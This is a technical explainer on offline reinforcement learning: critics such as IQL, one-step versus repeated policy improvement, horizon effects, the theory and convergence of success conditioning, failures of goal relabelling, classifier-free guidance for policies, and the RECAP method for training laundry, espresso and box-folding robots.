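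With exponential weights, the remedy is a learned Q-function, which averages over luck before the exponential is taken. An optimistic critic can have the same problem. Kostrikov and colleagues first consider applying the expectile directly to the target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, but this would favour lucky transitions and, with $\tau = 0.9$, value the gamble at 2.4. They therefore train two functions. $Q$ uses an ordinary squared error to average over what the environment does after an action, and $V$ takes the expectile over actions only. The gamble's value is then 0. In large environments, where the same state and action rarely occur twice, this averaging depends on the network giving similar values to similar states and actions.

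### One round or many

If one round can leave the robot stopping for 1, more rounds might seem clearly better. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that this is often untrue for a fixed dataset. They compared three procedures:

- A one-step method learns the behaviour policy's Q-function and improves the policy once.
- A multi-step method then estimates the new policy's Q-function from the same data, improves the policy again, and repeats.
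- An iterative method alternates small updates of the critic and the policy without finishing either.

All three improve the policy in the same way, using a KL penalty for leaving the data instead of weighted regression. These are averages of their scores on D4RL locomotion tasks.

| Data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policies, with or without expert data (six datasets) | 88.5 | 73.5 | 76.9 |
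| Random policies (three datasets) | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

They give two reasons why repetition does harm. First, as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy, the data contain fewer examples of what it does, so its values are harder to estimate. Second, repetition exploits the critic's errors, which in effect act as extra rewards. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the policy moves towards that action, the next critic passes the error back to earlier states, and the policy then moves further towards the action.

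Their illustration is a grid with one good square, worth 1, and many bad squares whose rewards average −0.5 but vary widely. In a limited dataset, some bad squares look good by chance. Later policies moved toward these overestimated squares, so the first policy did best. When the researchers changed the behaviour policy so that it covered the noisy squares better and reached the good one less reliably, several rounds did much better than one.

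One round is also enough in many environments. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures how many times value iteration must update the Q-function of a random policy before picking the highest-valued action is optimal. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) applies a similar test to benchmark environments with some randomness added. In more than half of them, picking the best action under the random policy's own values achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. Many others needed only a few updates. The two-door example also needs no updates, because a random policy would find the chest half the time, so continuing would be worth 5. But these results assume exact values, which a learner with limited data doesn't have.

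AntMaze is different because its larger mazes require stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues compared methods that all train the policy with exponential weights but use different critics. The table gives average scores.

| Method | What the critic evaluates | Locomotion (nine datasets) | AntMaze (six datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step method | Behaviour policy | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| AWAC | Current policy | 50.1 | 18.0 |
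| IQL | Better recorded actions | 76.9 | 63.0 |

On the four larger maze datasets, the one-step method scored at most 0.3, while IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since other researchers produced the one-step results using different network and batch sizes, but these differences probably can't explain such a large gap. AWAC's low scores show that repeatedly evaluating the current policy doesn't guarantee good credit assignment.

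Kostrikov and colleagues recorded one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones in a small U-shaped maze, where the robot moved to a random place 25% of the time. The one-step critic's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, because the random policy rarely reached the goal from far away. IQL's values closely matched the true optimal ones, and its policy was much better.

### Varying the critic and the policy separately

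In their 2024 experiments, Park and colleagues varied the critic, the method of turning it into a policy, and the amount of data used for each, for a total of 15,488 training runs. The table compares SARSA and IQL critics, with scores averaged over all the amounts of data.

| Task | Weighted regression, SARSA | Weighted regression, IQL | Critic's gradient plus cloning, SARSA | Critic's gradient plus cloning, IQL |
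|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AntMaze | 0 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79 | 80 | 83 | 86 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 94 | 99 | 193 | 191 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 78 | 71 | 131 | 101 |

In the large maze, no way of using the SARSA critic worked, so the critic was the bottleneck. The maze also has sparse rewards, long trajectories and poor data, so credit assignment should matter most there. On the walker and cheetah, changing the critic made less difference than changing how the policy used it. A critic can therefore assign credit well without the policy fully benefiting.

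In one goal-reaching maze, weighted regression improved much more when the policy had more training data than when the critic did, at every temperature tested. A policy that followed the critic's gradient could benefit from more data for either one, depending on how strongly the loss kept the policy close to the data.

Park and colleagues found a third bottleneck that a better critic alone won't fix, which is that the policy often generalizes poorly to states outside the original data. They let trained IQL agents continue learning in the environment and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents improved in the states they visited themselves but not in those from the original data, where the policy had often already learned good actions.

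### When the critic's horizon is too long

A critic that estimates value over a long horizon can still fail because its errors accumulate. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline methods, including IQL, on up to a billion recorded steps for four difficult robot tasks. None solved all four, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Larger networks helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

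To isolate the cause, the researchers built a combination lock, a chain of states with one correct action in each. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the chain grew, Q-learning with one-step targets deteriorated faster than Q-learning with 64-step targets, which passes values back through far fewer updates. $n$-step returns also improved results considerably on the robot tasks. The researchers argue that long horizons also make the policy harder to learn, because the right action depends on the state in more complicated ways.

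Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, calculate how the critic's errors add up. Take a deterministic chain of $H$ steps, and let $e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$ be the mismatch between neighbouring estimates. If the final value is known, the error at step $t$ is exactly the sum of the later mismatches:

$$Q_t - Q_t^{\text{true}} = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} e_k$$

Training makes each mismatch small, but their sum can still be large. With 400 steps and typical mismatches of 0.1, the first estimate is off by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$ if the mismatches are independent, and by 40 if they all have the same sign. Such an error distorts the regression weights unless it affects all actions in a state equally.

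Longer targets contain fewer mismatches, but they include the consequences of bad recorded actions. If $L$ is the mean squared mismatch and $\bar A$ the average advantage of the recorded actions under the policy being evaluated, the squared error at the start is roughly

$$\frac{H}{n} L + \Big(1 - \frac1n\Big)^2 H^2 \bar A^2$$

With the same 400 steps and 10-step targets, the typical error falls from 2 to 0.6 if the recorded actions are as good as the policy's own. If they are worse by 0.01 on average, the error rises to 3.7.

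Shortening the horizon can also remove necessary information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and deterministic dynamics. In the doors example, the chest gives its reward on the third step, so a critic that counted only the first two rewards, with no estimate of later rewards, would assign continuing a value of 0 whichever door the robot chose.

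Xu and colleagues instead choose the length of each target separately. Their method extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a clone of the behaviour policy. They derive this rule from the same ideal policy as advantage-weighted regression, in the limit of zero temperature. On the combination lock, the method had the lowest value error across horizons, and it outperformed one-step and fixed $n$-step targets on long robot tasks. Most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps.

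## What does imitating successes optimize, and what happens when it is repeated?

Daniel Russo proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating successful episodes finds, to a first approximation, the largest improvement available within a data-determined limit on how far the policy may move. In success conditioning, every episode either succeeds or fails, and the new policy imitates the actions from the successes. Examples include filtered behaviour cloning and, if all returns are 0 or 1, a decision transformer with a target of 1.

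Let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour policy, and let each success earn a reward of 1. $V(s)$ is then the probability that $\pi_0$ succeeds from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability that it succeeds after taking action $a$ there. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates the successes is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\Big(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\Big)$$

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions, which succeed 20% and 60% of the time. Its success rate $V$ is 40%, so imitating its successes multiplies the probabilities of choosing these actions by 0.5 and 1.5, giving 25% and 75%. The success rate rises to 50%.

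### Improvement, change and influence

In this example, the success rate rose by a quarter of its old value. Russo shows that two other quantities must then equal a quarter as well. One is the size of the policy change, measured by the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)^2$$

Both probabilities changed by half, so the average squared change is 0.25. The other quantity is the *action-influence*, $\mathcal{I}(s)$, which measures how much the behaviour policy's random choice of action affects success. It is the variance of $Q$ across those actions, divided by $V^2$. Here the standard deviation is 0.2, which is half of $V$, so the action-influence is also 0.25.

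The general identity holds in every state:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathcal{I}(s)$$

The proof is short. According to the formula for $\pi_+$, the relative change in an action's probability is $A/V$, so the $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(A/V)^2$ under $\pi_0$. This is also the action-influence, because the advantage is $Q$ minus its average. For the remaining term, the average advantage under $\pi_+$ is

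$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\Big(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\Big)A(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}[A(s,a)^2]}{V(s)}$$

since advantages average to zero under $\pi_0$. Dividing by $V$ gives the same quantity once more.

The first term of the identity measures only the gain from changing one action and then going back to the behaviour policy. The new policy also makes better choices later, so its success rate rises by at least this much from every state. Exact success conditioning therefore never makes a policy worse, but it can still leave the policy far from optimal, as in the gambling game.

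This guarantee assumes that the behaviour policy's choices depend only on the state the learner observes. If several policies generated the data, Russo suggests including the whole history in the state, but that doesn't help with facts hidden from the learner, such as the traffic report.

### The optimization problem

To a first approximation, the total improvement is the new policy's average advantage in the states that the behaviour policy visits. The approximation ignores the fact that the new policy will visit other states. Success conditioning maximizes this sum subject to

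$$\sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$$

where $d_+(s)$ is the average number of visits to $s$ in a successful episode.

To see why, let $x = \pi/\pi_0 - 1$ be the relative change in an action's probability, and let $y = A/V$. If we average over the states in successful episodes and the behaviour policy's actions there, the objective is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ and the constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}[x^2] \le \mathbb{E}[y^2]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

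$$\mathbb{E}[xy] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]} \le \mathbb{E}[y^2]$$

Setting $x = y$ reaches this maximum, and $x = y$ is exactly the formula for $\pi_+$.

The limit equals the distance that success conditioning moves the policy, rather than a value chosen in advance. The theorem shows that no other policy within that distance has a larger first-order improvement. It doesn't show whether the distance is sensible, because success conditioning itself sets the limit.

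Advantage-weighted regression solves a similar problem with a KL limit, which lets the new policy take rare actions more often. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 times. The new policy can take it at most about 1% of the time under a $\chi^2$ limit of 1, and at most about 16% under a KL limit of 1. Both limits let the new policy drop old actions entirely. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method, measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which forces the new policy to keep taking every old action at least occasionally.

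Russo describes success conditioning as conservative for these reasons, but its steps can be large. If a policy opens the right door 5% of the time and the wrong door never leads to success, the action-influence is 19 and the new policy always opens the right door. The steps are small when all actions succeed about equally often.

His example of failure is a choice between two slot machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time. After one round of success conditioning, it pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Always pulling the better arm would give 50.5%, so the round closes only 1% of the gap. More data wouldn't make this improvement larger, although enough data would easily show which arm is better.

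This kind of failure is easy to detect. The $\chi^2$ divergence depends only on the two policies' action probabilities, so a developer can measure it on recorded successes without running the new policy. A tiny change means a tiny improvement. With a real network, a large change is a less reliable sign of a large improvement, because errors in fitting the data also change the policy. Russo leaves open how useful the measure is in large-scale training.

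He also bounds how much those errors can change the success rate. In a deterministic environment, if the fitted policy's total cross-entropy over a successful episode exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$ on average, its success rate differs from the ideal policy's by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. An excess of 0.02 therefore changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. In a stochastic environment the bound is looser, because successful episodes contain lucky transitions and may visit different states than the policy will.

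### REINFORCE as the case with fresh data

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, whose gradient appeared in the first section. It turns out to be success conditioning with fresh data for every gradient step. Let $\rho$ be the behaviour policy's success rate and $\ell$ the imitation loss on its successes. Averaging over successes is the same as averaging over all episodes with a weight of $1/\rho$ on each success and 0 on each failure. At the moment when the policy being trained still equals the behaviour policy, the gradient of the loss is therefore

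$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R_0 \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

which is the REINFORCE gradient divided by the success rate. If 1% of episodes succeed, the imitation step is 100 times as large for the same learning rate.

The two methods start to differ after the first step. REINFORCE needs new episodes, whereas success conditioning can keep training on the old successes because its target, $\pi_+$, depends only on the policy that generated them. Russo points out that this matters when collecting and labelling episodes takes much more resources than additional training steps.

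### Returns between success and failure

When returns vary continuously, imitating successes requires a definition of success. One way to define it without changing the original goal is to rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, so that an episode with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being a success. A policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, and every result above applies. Weighting each episode by its rescaled return gives the same loss on average, without the noise from random labels.

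The rescaling has to be linear. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* shows that certain increasing transformations of the reward can change the best policy, although Peters and Schaal claimed in 2007 that they would not.

A threshold is a more common way to define success, and Russo treats it as a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the real objective. He compares the improvement in average advantage at a state when the labels come from the proxy with the improvement when they come from the faithful conversion. If $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ and $\tilde A$ are the action-influence and advantage under the proxy, the ratio of the two improvements is

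$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}} \times \text{Corr}_{a \sim \pi_0}\big(A(s,a),\, \tilde A(s,a)\big)$$

A proxy therefore helps if it separates the actions more sharply, as long as it still ranks them roughly correctly.

The robot can again stop for a reward of 1 or continue to a chest that, by chance, contains 10 only 5% of the time. The behaviour policy chooses each option half the time and averages 0.75. With faithful labels, the robot stops two-thirds of the time, which raises the average by 0.083. If only a return of 10 counts as a success, the robot always continues and the average falls by 0.25. The proxy's action-influence is nine times as large, but its correlation with the true advantage is −1, so the ratio of the proxy's change in average to that from faithful labels is $\sqrt{9} \times (-1) = -3$.

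Suppose the robot gets the 10 only if it then chooses the correct one of two doors, which the behaviour policy does 5% of the time. The ratio at the first choice is still −3, but the threshold now works perfectly because the robot also learns to choose the correct door and earns 10. The formula doesn't account for this improvement because it calculates the value of continuing as if the behaviour policy would choose the door. It is exact for single decisions but can be misleading over several steps.

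Russo illustrates the effect of different thresholds with 100 arms, which the behaviour policy pulls equally often. One special arm gives rewards close to 0.9. The other 99 give rewards that average 0.5 but tend to be near 0 or 1. With faithful labels, the probability of choosing the special arm rises only from 1% to 1.8%. With a threshold of 0.8, the special arm succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical ordinary arm, so its probability rises to about 3%. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm succeeds less than 2% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical ordinary arm, so its probability falls below 1% and the average reward drops below that of the behaviour policy. Raising the target return can therefore help up to a point, after which it selects the arms with the most variable rewards.

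### Repeating success conditioning

One round rarely finds the best policy, but the agent can run its new policy, collect fresh episodes and imitate the successes again. With faithful labels, the robot with two doors does surprisingly well:

| Round | Chance of stopping | Chance of the right door | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 17% | 100% | 8.5 |
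| 3 | 2% | 100% | 9.8 |

As with exponential weights, the first round makes stopping more likely but leaves the choice of door unchanged, and the next rounds correct that choice.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that this generally works. Round $k$ multiplies each action's probability by its relative value:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)}$$

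If the sets of states and actions are finite, updates are exact, rewards are never negative and every state offers some chance of reward, the policy's value converges to that of the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy could take. An action with zero probability stays at zero because each update multiplies its current probability.

The idea behind the proof is that values never fall from one round to the next and cannot exceed the best possible value, so they must converge. If they converged while some available action was still 10% better than the policy's average, each further round would multiply that action's probability by about 1.1 until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. The policy's value in every state must therefore approach that of the best available action, which is the condition for an optimal policy.

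Reward-weighted regression uses the same update when its weights are proportional to returns. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* had already proved in 2021 that this method converges, assuming positive rewards and an initial policy that can take every action. It also showed that the remaining error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but did not show how many rounds it takes to reach that rate.

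### How many rounds it takes

For a single decision, we can calculate the policy after $k$ rounds directly. Each arm's probability is proportional to its initial probability times its success rate to the power $k$. In the example with two nearly equal arms, the odds in favour of the better one are

$$\Big(\frac{0.505}{0.495}\Big)^k \approx e^{0.02k}$$

After 10 rounds the policy pulls the better arm 55% of the time, and after 100 rounds 88%. Reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes $\ln 99 / 0.02 \approx 230$ rounds. If the arms succeeded 10% and 20% of the time, the odds would double every round and seven rounds would be enough.

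Because the speed depends on the *ratio* of the values, the faithful conversion can make learning much slower. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 2. If returns elsewhere in the task can be as low as −100, the conversion has to add 100 to every return before scaling, which turns 1 and 2 into 101 and 102. The better action then takes 467 rounds to reach 99% probability instead of seven. Exponential weights avoid this because the added constant cancels out, but they require choosing a temperature.

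For single decisions, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, their bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the task and can be very large. With a discount of 0.9 and an initial policy that has an action worth at least 0.5 in every state, one version of the bound gives $p \approx 98$, so halving $\varepsilon$ would multiply the bound by about $2^{98}$. The bound covers the worst case, and typical tasks may need far fewer rounds, as the robot did. Value iteration needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds even in long tasks, but it requires an explicit value for each action.

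The slow pace keeps new episodes similar to the old ones and keeps the policy trying every useful action, so fresh data continue to show how good each one is. With limited data, however, an action can disappear by chance. If it accounts for 1% of successes, a sample of 100 successes will omit it 37% of the time, and a policy that fits the sample exactly will never take it again. Russo warns that repeated success conditioning could stall in this way because nothing forces it to explore.

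### Learning from commands that failed

Upside-down reinforcement learning and goal-conditioned supervised learning also alternate between acting and imitating, but they relabel failures instead of discarding them. This gives them far more training data but removes the guarantee of improvement.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with two goals and two actions. The agent receives each goal half the time. The right action for a goal reaches it 60% of the time and otherwise reaches the other goal. The table compares relabelling every attempt with imitating only the attempts that reached their intended goal, assuming unlimited data.

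| Round | Right action (all attempts relabelled) | Success rate | Right action (intended successes only) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 60% | 52% | 88% | 58% |
| 12 | 60% | 52% | 99% | 60% |

With relabelling, the policy stops changing after one round. By symmetry, the attempts at both goals together always contain equal numbers of each action. Among the attempts that reached a particular goal, 60% used the right action, so the next policy uses it 60% of the time, however good the previous policy was. If training starts from the best policy, its success rate drops from 60% to 52% in one round. Despite the paper's title, the policy in this example then stays at 52% instead of drifting further and further away.

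The same problem provably occurs whenever two goals require different actions in the same state, one step before the end, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. A policy could learn to avoid the wrong action completely only if that action never reached the goal.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the problem by splitting each round into two steps. If $\pi_k(a \mid s, g)$ is the policy for goal $g$, relabelling first averages the policies for all goals and then improves the average:

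$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\pi_k(a \mid s, g), \qquad \pi_{k+1}(a \mid s, g) \propto \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,\bar Q(s, a, g)$$

Here $P(g \mid s)$ is how often the agent was pursuing $g$ when it was in $s$, and $\bar Q$ is the probability of reaching $g$ if the average policy continues. The second step is an ordinary round of success conditioning, so the result is always at least as good as the average policy. But the averaging discards what the agent had learned about each goal separately, and the second step may not make up for that loss. In one of their examples, a round lowers performance by 13%, and they prove that in some environments the policy for a goal gets worse with every round.

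Averaging does little harm if different goals take the agent to different states or call for similar actions, but it does more when one goal dominates the data. In a small navigation task, an agent trained with relabelling received one goal nine times as often as another and never learned the best route to the less common goal.

### Undoing the average

Eysenbach and colleagues propose a fix that trains a second policy by plain behaviour cloning, without telling it the goal. This second policy learns the average $\bar\pi$. Dividing the goal-conditioned policy by it leaves a quantity proportional to $\bar Q$, which they use to reweight the *old* policy for the goal:

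$$\tilde\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s, g) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s, g)\,\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s, g)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}$$

In the example with two goals, the ratio is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ for the right action and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for the wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of the right action by 1.5. This gives exactly the same results as imitating only intended successes, but the agent still learns from every attempt. To act, the agent samples several actions from the old policy and picks one with probability proportional to its ratio.

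This is not quite enough over several steps, because $\bar Q$ is calculated as if the average policy chose every action after the first. The proof of convergence therefore uses an attempt at one goal as an example for another only if the policies for the two goals would have produced that attempt with nearly equal probability. The experiments did not apply this restriction.

On the original benchmark for goal-conditioned supervised learning, the median improvement from the fix was only 3%. It was 149% when the researchers skewed the distribution of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suspect that the original benchmark was easy for relabelling because its data were close to uniform.

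If the user cares about only one goal, a simpler solution is for the agent to pursue that goal in every new episode. Its policy is then not averaged with policies for other goals, and repeated training converges to the best policy if each update is exact. The failure of relabelling therefore doesn't conflict with Brun and Sun's theorem. Success conditioning and relabelling both multiply a policy by a value, but success conditioning uses the policy that was pursuing that success, whereas relabelling uses a mixture of policies pursuing different goals.

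### Close to deterministic

The averaging does no damage in a deterministic environment, because each action either lets an agent that chooses well afterwards reach the goal in the time left or makes the goal unreachable. One round of relabelling is then enough to produce an optimal policy if the first policy tries every action, as Ghosh and colleagues had shown for goals. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) that later rounds keep the policy optimal.

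Slight randomness in the environment lowers performance only slightly. In the example with two goals, if the right action works 99% of the time, relabelling settles at a success rate of about 98%, compared with the best possible 99%. This fits the researchers' near-optimality result for environments with little randomness.

The sudden jumps in performance occur in environments that are already stochastic but in which some transitions are impossible. Making such a transition possible, even with a tiny probability, can greatly change the success rate after the second round. Near a deterministic environment, the *policy* can also change suddenly, because several actions may be equally good and a small disturbance can shift the choice between them. Its success rate hardly changes, since it still chooses among good actions.

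Štrupl and colleagues also show that relabelling becomes reward-weighted regression if the agent trains only on attempts that fulfilled their original command. Training this way converges in stochastic environments too, although the agent learns from far fewer examples. Srivastava and colleagues' agent can end up training this way unintentionally, because it keeps its best episodes and takes new commands from them. If every return is 0 or 1 and each label covers the rest of the episode, the buffer gradually fills with episodes in which the agent aimed for 1 and got it. But the same preference for high returns can lower the average return in environments where aiming for a rare high return often leads to a dead end and a moderate return is easy to get.

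## How well do advantage-conditioned policies work in practice?

Advantage-conditioned policies have made real robots faster and more reliable at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. However, the advantage input can have little effect on the actions of a policy trained this way, and much recent work aims to increase that effect.

### Amplifying the label

Classifier-free guidance is a technique from image generation that strengthens the effect of a label. A developer trains one network both with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference between its two predictions. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to policies in a method named CFGRL.

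A critic first labels each recorded action "good" if its estimated advantage is at least zero, and "bad" otherwise. The network then learns to imitate all the actions with the label as an input, but the program hides the label 10% of the time, so the network also learns what the data look like overall. CFGRL uses a flow policy, and at each step from noise to action the program combines two predicted directions:

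$$v = v_{\text{no label}} + w\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{no label}})$$

With $w = 0$ the agent is a plain clone, and with $w = 1$ it follows the policy conditioned on "good". A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference. If $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, the ideal result is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\mu(a \mid s)}\right)^w \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, P(\text{good} \mid s, a)^w$$

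where the second step is Bayes' rule. Suppose two actions are equally common, and the label is "good" for 80% of the examples of one and 40% of the other. The policy takes the better action 67% of the time with $w = 1$ and 89% with $w = 3$.

Frans and colleagues prove that such a policy is never worse than the behaviour policy, provided that $P(\text{good} \mid s,a)$ never falls as the advantage rises. Let $f(A)$ be any non-negative function with this property. Reweighting the behaviour policy by $f$ changes the average action value in a state to

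$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[f(A)\,Q]}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[f(A)]} \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q] = V(s)$$

The inequality holds because $f(A)$ and $Q$ rise together, so they cannot be negatively correlated. If the new policy's actions are on average at least as good as the old policy's in every state, the new policy is at least as good overall. Raising $f$ to the power $w$ keeps it increasing, so the guarantee holds for any amount of guidance.

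It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which real systems don't have. In the experiments, performance usually rose with $w$ but sometimes fell when $w$ became too large. If an action is labeled good or bad only by whether its advantage is at least zero, $P(\text{good} \mid s,a)$ is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but found that changing $w$ still helped. The benefit must therefore come from differences between the real system and the ideal one, such as the network's imperfect fit.

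They compared CFGRL with other ways of training a policy from the same IQL critic. The table gives average success rates.

| Tasks | Weighted regression (flow or diffusion policy) | Flow Q-learning | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, nine simulated tasks | 27.8 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| Robomimic, eight robot-arm tasks | 45.6 | 38.0 | 56.3 |

Results varied a lot between the four training runs on some tasks. A practical advantage of CFGRL is that a developer can try several values of $w$ on one trained network, while weighted regression needs a new training run for each temperature. The developer still has to test those values, usually in the environment.

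Guidance can also work without a critic. Goal-conditioned cloning already favours actions in proportion to how often they led to the goal, which corresponds to $w = 1$. Setting $w = 3$ raised the average success rate on 17 tasks from 19% to 24%, and from 28% to 41% when one policy chose subgoals for another. For a single decision, $w = 3$ gives the same policy as three rounds of success conditioning. Over several steps, guidance is weaker because it doesn't update the estimates of what happens after the first action.

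### Training robots with RECAP

The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested advantage conditioning on a much larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, RECAP, and the model they trained with it. The model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task, RECAP repeats four steps:

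1. Robots attempt the task, and people mark each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A critic learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The critic's estimates determine whether each action gets a positive or a negative label.
4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an input.

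The reward is 0 for the last step of a success, a large penalty for a failure and −1 for every other step. The value of a state is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, and it is very low where failure is likely. The critic fits observed returns, so it evaluates the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Amin and colleagues say that a Q-function trained on off-policy data could do better, but they found this simpler critic highly reliable.

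To estimate an action's advantage, the program compares the critic's values 50 steps apart:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 1,000 more steps and then, 50 steps later, predicts only 900, the advantage is $-50 - 900 + 1000 = 50$, meaning the robot has saved 50 steps relative to the first prediction. The estimate uses a single recorded outcome, so it can't separate luck during those 50 steps from skill.

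An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task, usually so that about 40% of the robot's recent data qualifies. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy learned from demonstrations was successful but slow, only about 10% qualified. The label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", is ordinary text placed just before the actions in the model's input. Training omits the label 30% of the time so that developers can use guidance later. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well.

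In each round, the team retrained the critic and the policy from their pretrained versions instead of the latest ones, which helped prevent drift. They mostly used the advantage label without extra guidance. Strong guidance could push movements to the edge of what the model had learned and make them too aggressive, so the team preferred to require better actions by raising the threshold.

The table compares the final policies with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

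| Task | Time limit | New episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success still below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
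| Cardboard boxes | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 without corrections and 360 with | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Improvement was sometimes uneven. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The robots also worked for long periods, including 13 hours making espresso.

In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up, and the robot started from a position where the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of training raised the success rate to 97%. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it isn't clear how much the robot learned by itself.

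### Conditioning, weighting and PPO on the same data

The new episodes could have improved the robots with any training method, so Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the T-shirt data with advantage-weighted regression and a version of PPO. Neither method readily improved on the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy worked much more slowly. PPO was stable only when each update could change the policy very little, and the resulting policy performed poorly.

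This comparison is good evidence for the complete RECAP recipe but weaker evidence for conditioning itself. The two alternatives started from a model that had not been pretrained with advantage labels. PPO also normally relies on fresh data, which is hard to collect on real robots. The comparison covers only one task.

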